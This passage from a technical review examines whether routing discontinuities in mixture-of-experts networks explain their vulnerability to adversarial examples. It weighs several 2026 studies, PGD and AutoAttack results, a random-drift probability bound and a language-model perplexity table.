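They conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The experts are ordinary continuous networks, so most of the fragility seems to come from the continuous part of the model. But the altered picture may also have changed the routing, and the test doesn't distinguish a jump in the routing from a continuous change in the routing weights.

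In the first row, the whole model's true accuracy under attack can't be higher than 3.11%, because an attacker who targets the whole model can use any perturbation that works against the experts. PGD against the whole model still left accuracy at 52.54%. Including the router in the search therefore hid many adversarial examples, much as k-WTA did, though the cause need not be a jump. The effect was smaller for transformers on TinyImageNet, where AutoAttack did better against the whole model than against the experts.

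During Zhang and colleagues' adversarial training, accuracy suddenly dropped both with and without attacks. They blame the switching of experts, saying the router had begun to send altered pictures to an expert that training had not made robust. When they also trained the highest-ranked unselected expert to give stable outputs, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.74% to 69.09% with top-1 routing. However, PGD had missed most of the adversarial examples in their first experiment, so the 69.09% may be too high.

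On CIFAR-100, Pavlitska and colleagues found that mixture layers near the end of a ResNet made it clearly more robust with adversarial training but only slightly more robust without it. Some single experts did better under attack than the full mixture. The simpler explanation is that the router had sent those experts most of the training pictures, so they got most of the adversarial training. The routing jump could also do harm, since using a single expert removes it.

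*FaceMoE* (2026), a model for recognising faces in low-resolution pictures, sends about a third of the image patches to each of three experts under every attack tested. The paper concludes that the router isn't sensitive to adversarial noise. But the shares would stay the same even if every patch switched experts, as long as each expert gained as many patches as it lost.

### Whether the jump itself causes the errors

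None of these studies attributes adversarial examples to the routing jump. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) shows that specialised experts can do worse than a dense model when a perturbation sends an input to the wrong expert. But the perturbation in its theorem is an input meant for the other expert, multiplied by more than 1, which is far too large to count as an adversarial perturbation.

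The most detailed study of the jumps is *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, by Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). They note that routing ties have zero total volume, but that this alone doesn't put them far from ordinary inputs. The rational numbers also have zero total length, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to every real number. Routing ties, however, lie on finitely many flat surfaces, so inside a large ball, the share of inputs within ε of a tie shrinks at least in proportion to ε.

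They also prove that an input that drifts at random will eventually hit a tie. If r is the distance to the nearest tie and the drift has a standard deviation of √t in each direction after time t, the probability of having hit one by then is at least

2 · (1 − Φ(r/√t)).

This is about 32% when √t equals r. A random drift is certain to hit eventually only because it can travel arbitrarily far, whereas an attacker has to stay close to the original picture. Tran Huu and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations to future work.

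To show the size of a jump, they trained a small model on CIFAR-10 with 32 experts and top-4 routing, and chose an input with a large jump at the nearest tie. As they shrank the step across the tie toward zero, the difference in output did not shrink to zero. It did once they removed the jump by letting experts just below the cutoff fade in gradually.

Their tests on language models come closest to showing how the jumps affect a network under attack. They trained models on Wikipedia text and evaluated them on clean and attacked versions of the test text. The table gives the perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability.

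| Routing | Jumps at test time? | Clean text | Attacked text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | yes | 35.52 | 44.18 | 8.66 |
| Top-2 after training with smoothing | yes | 34.62 | 43.18 | 8.56 |
| Smoothed top-2 | no | 34.35 | 42.85 | 8.50 |
| ReLU-based routing | no | 35.35 | 44.00 | 8.65 |

Most of the smoothed model's reduction in perplexity on attacked text also appears on clean text, although Tran Huu and colleagues present it as a gain in robustness. The attack raised perplexity by 24% to 25% in all four models, whether or not they had jumps, so the jumps probably contributed little to the damage. An attack designed to push inputs across ties might affect the models with jumps more, but the paper doesn't describe its attack that way.

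A more direct test would be to take adversarial examples for a mixture-of-experts model, force each one through the experts that the router selected for the original input, and count how many are then labelled correctly. If most are still mislabelled, the change of experts did not cause the errors.
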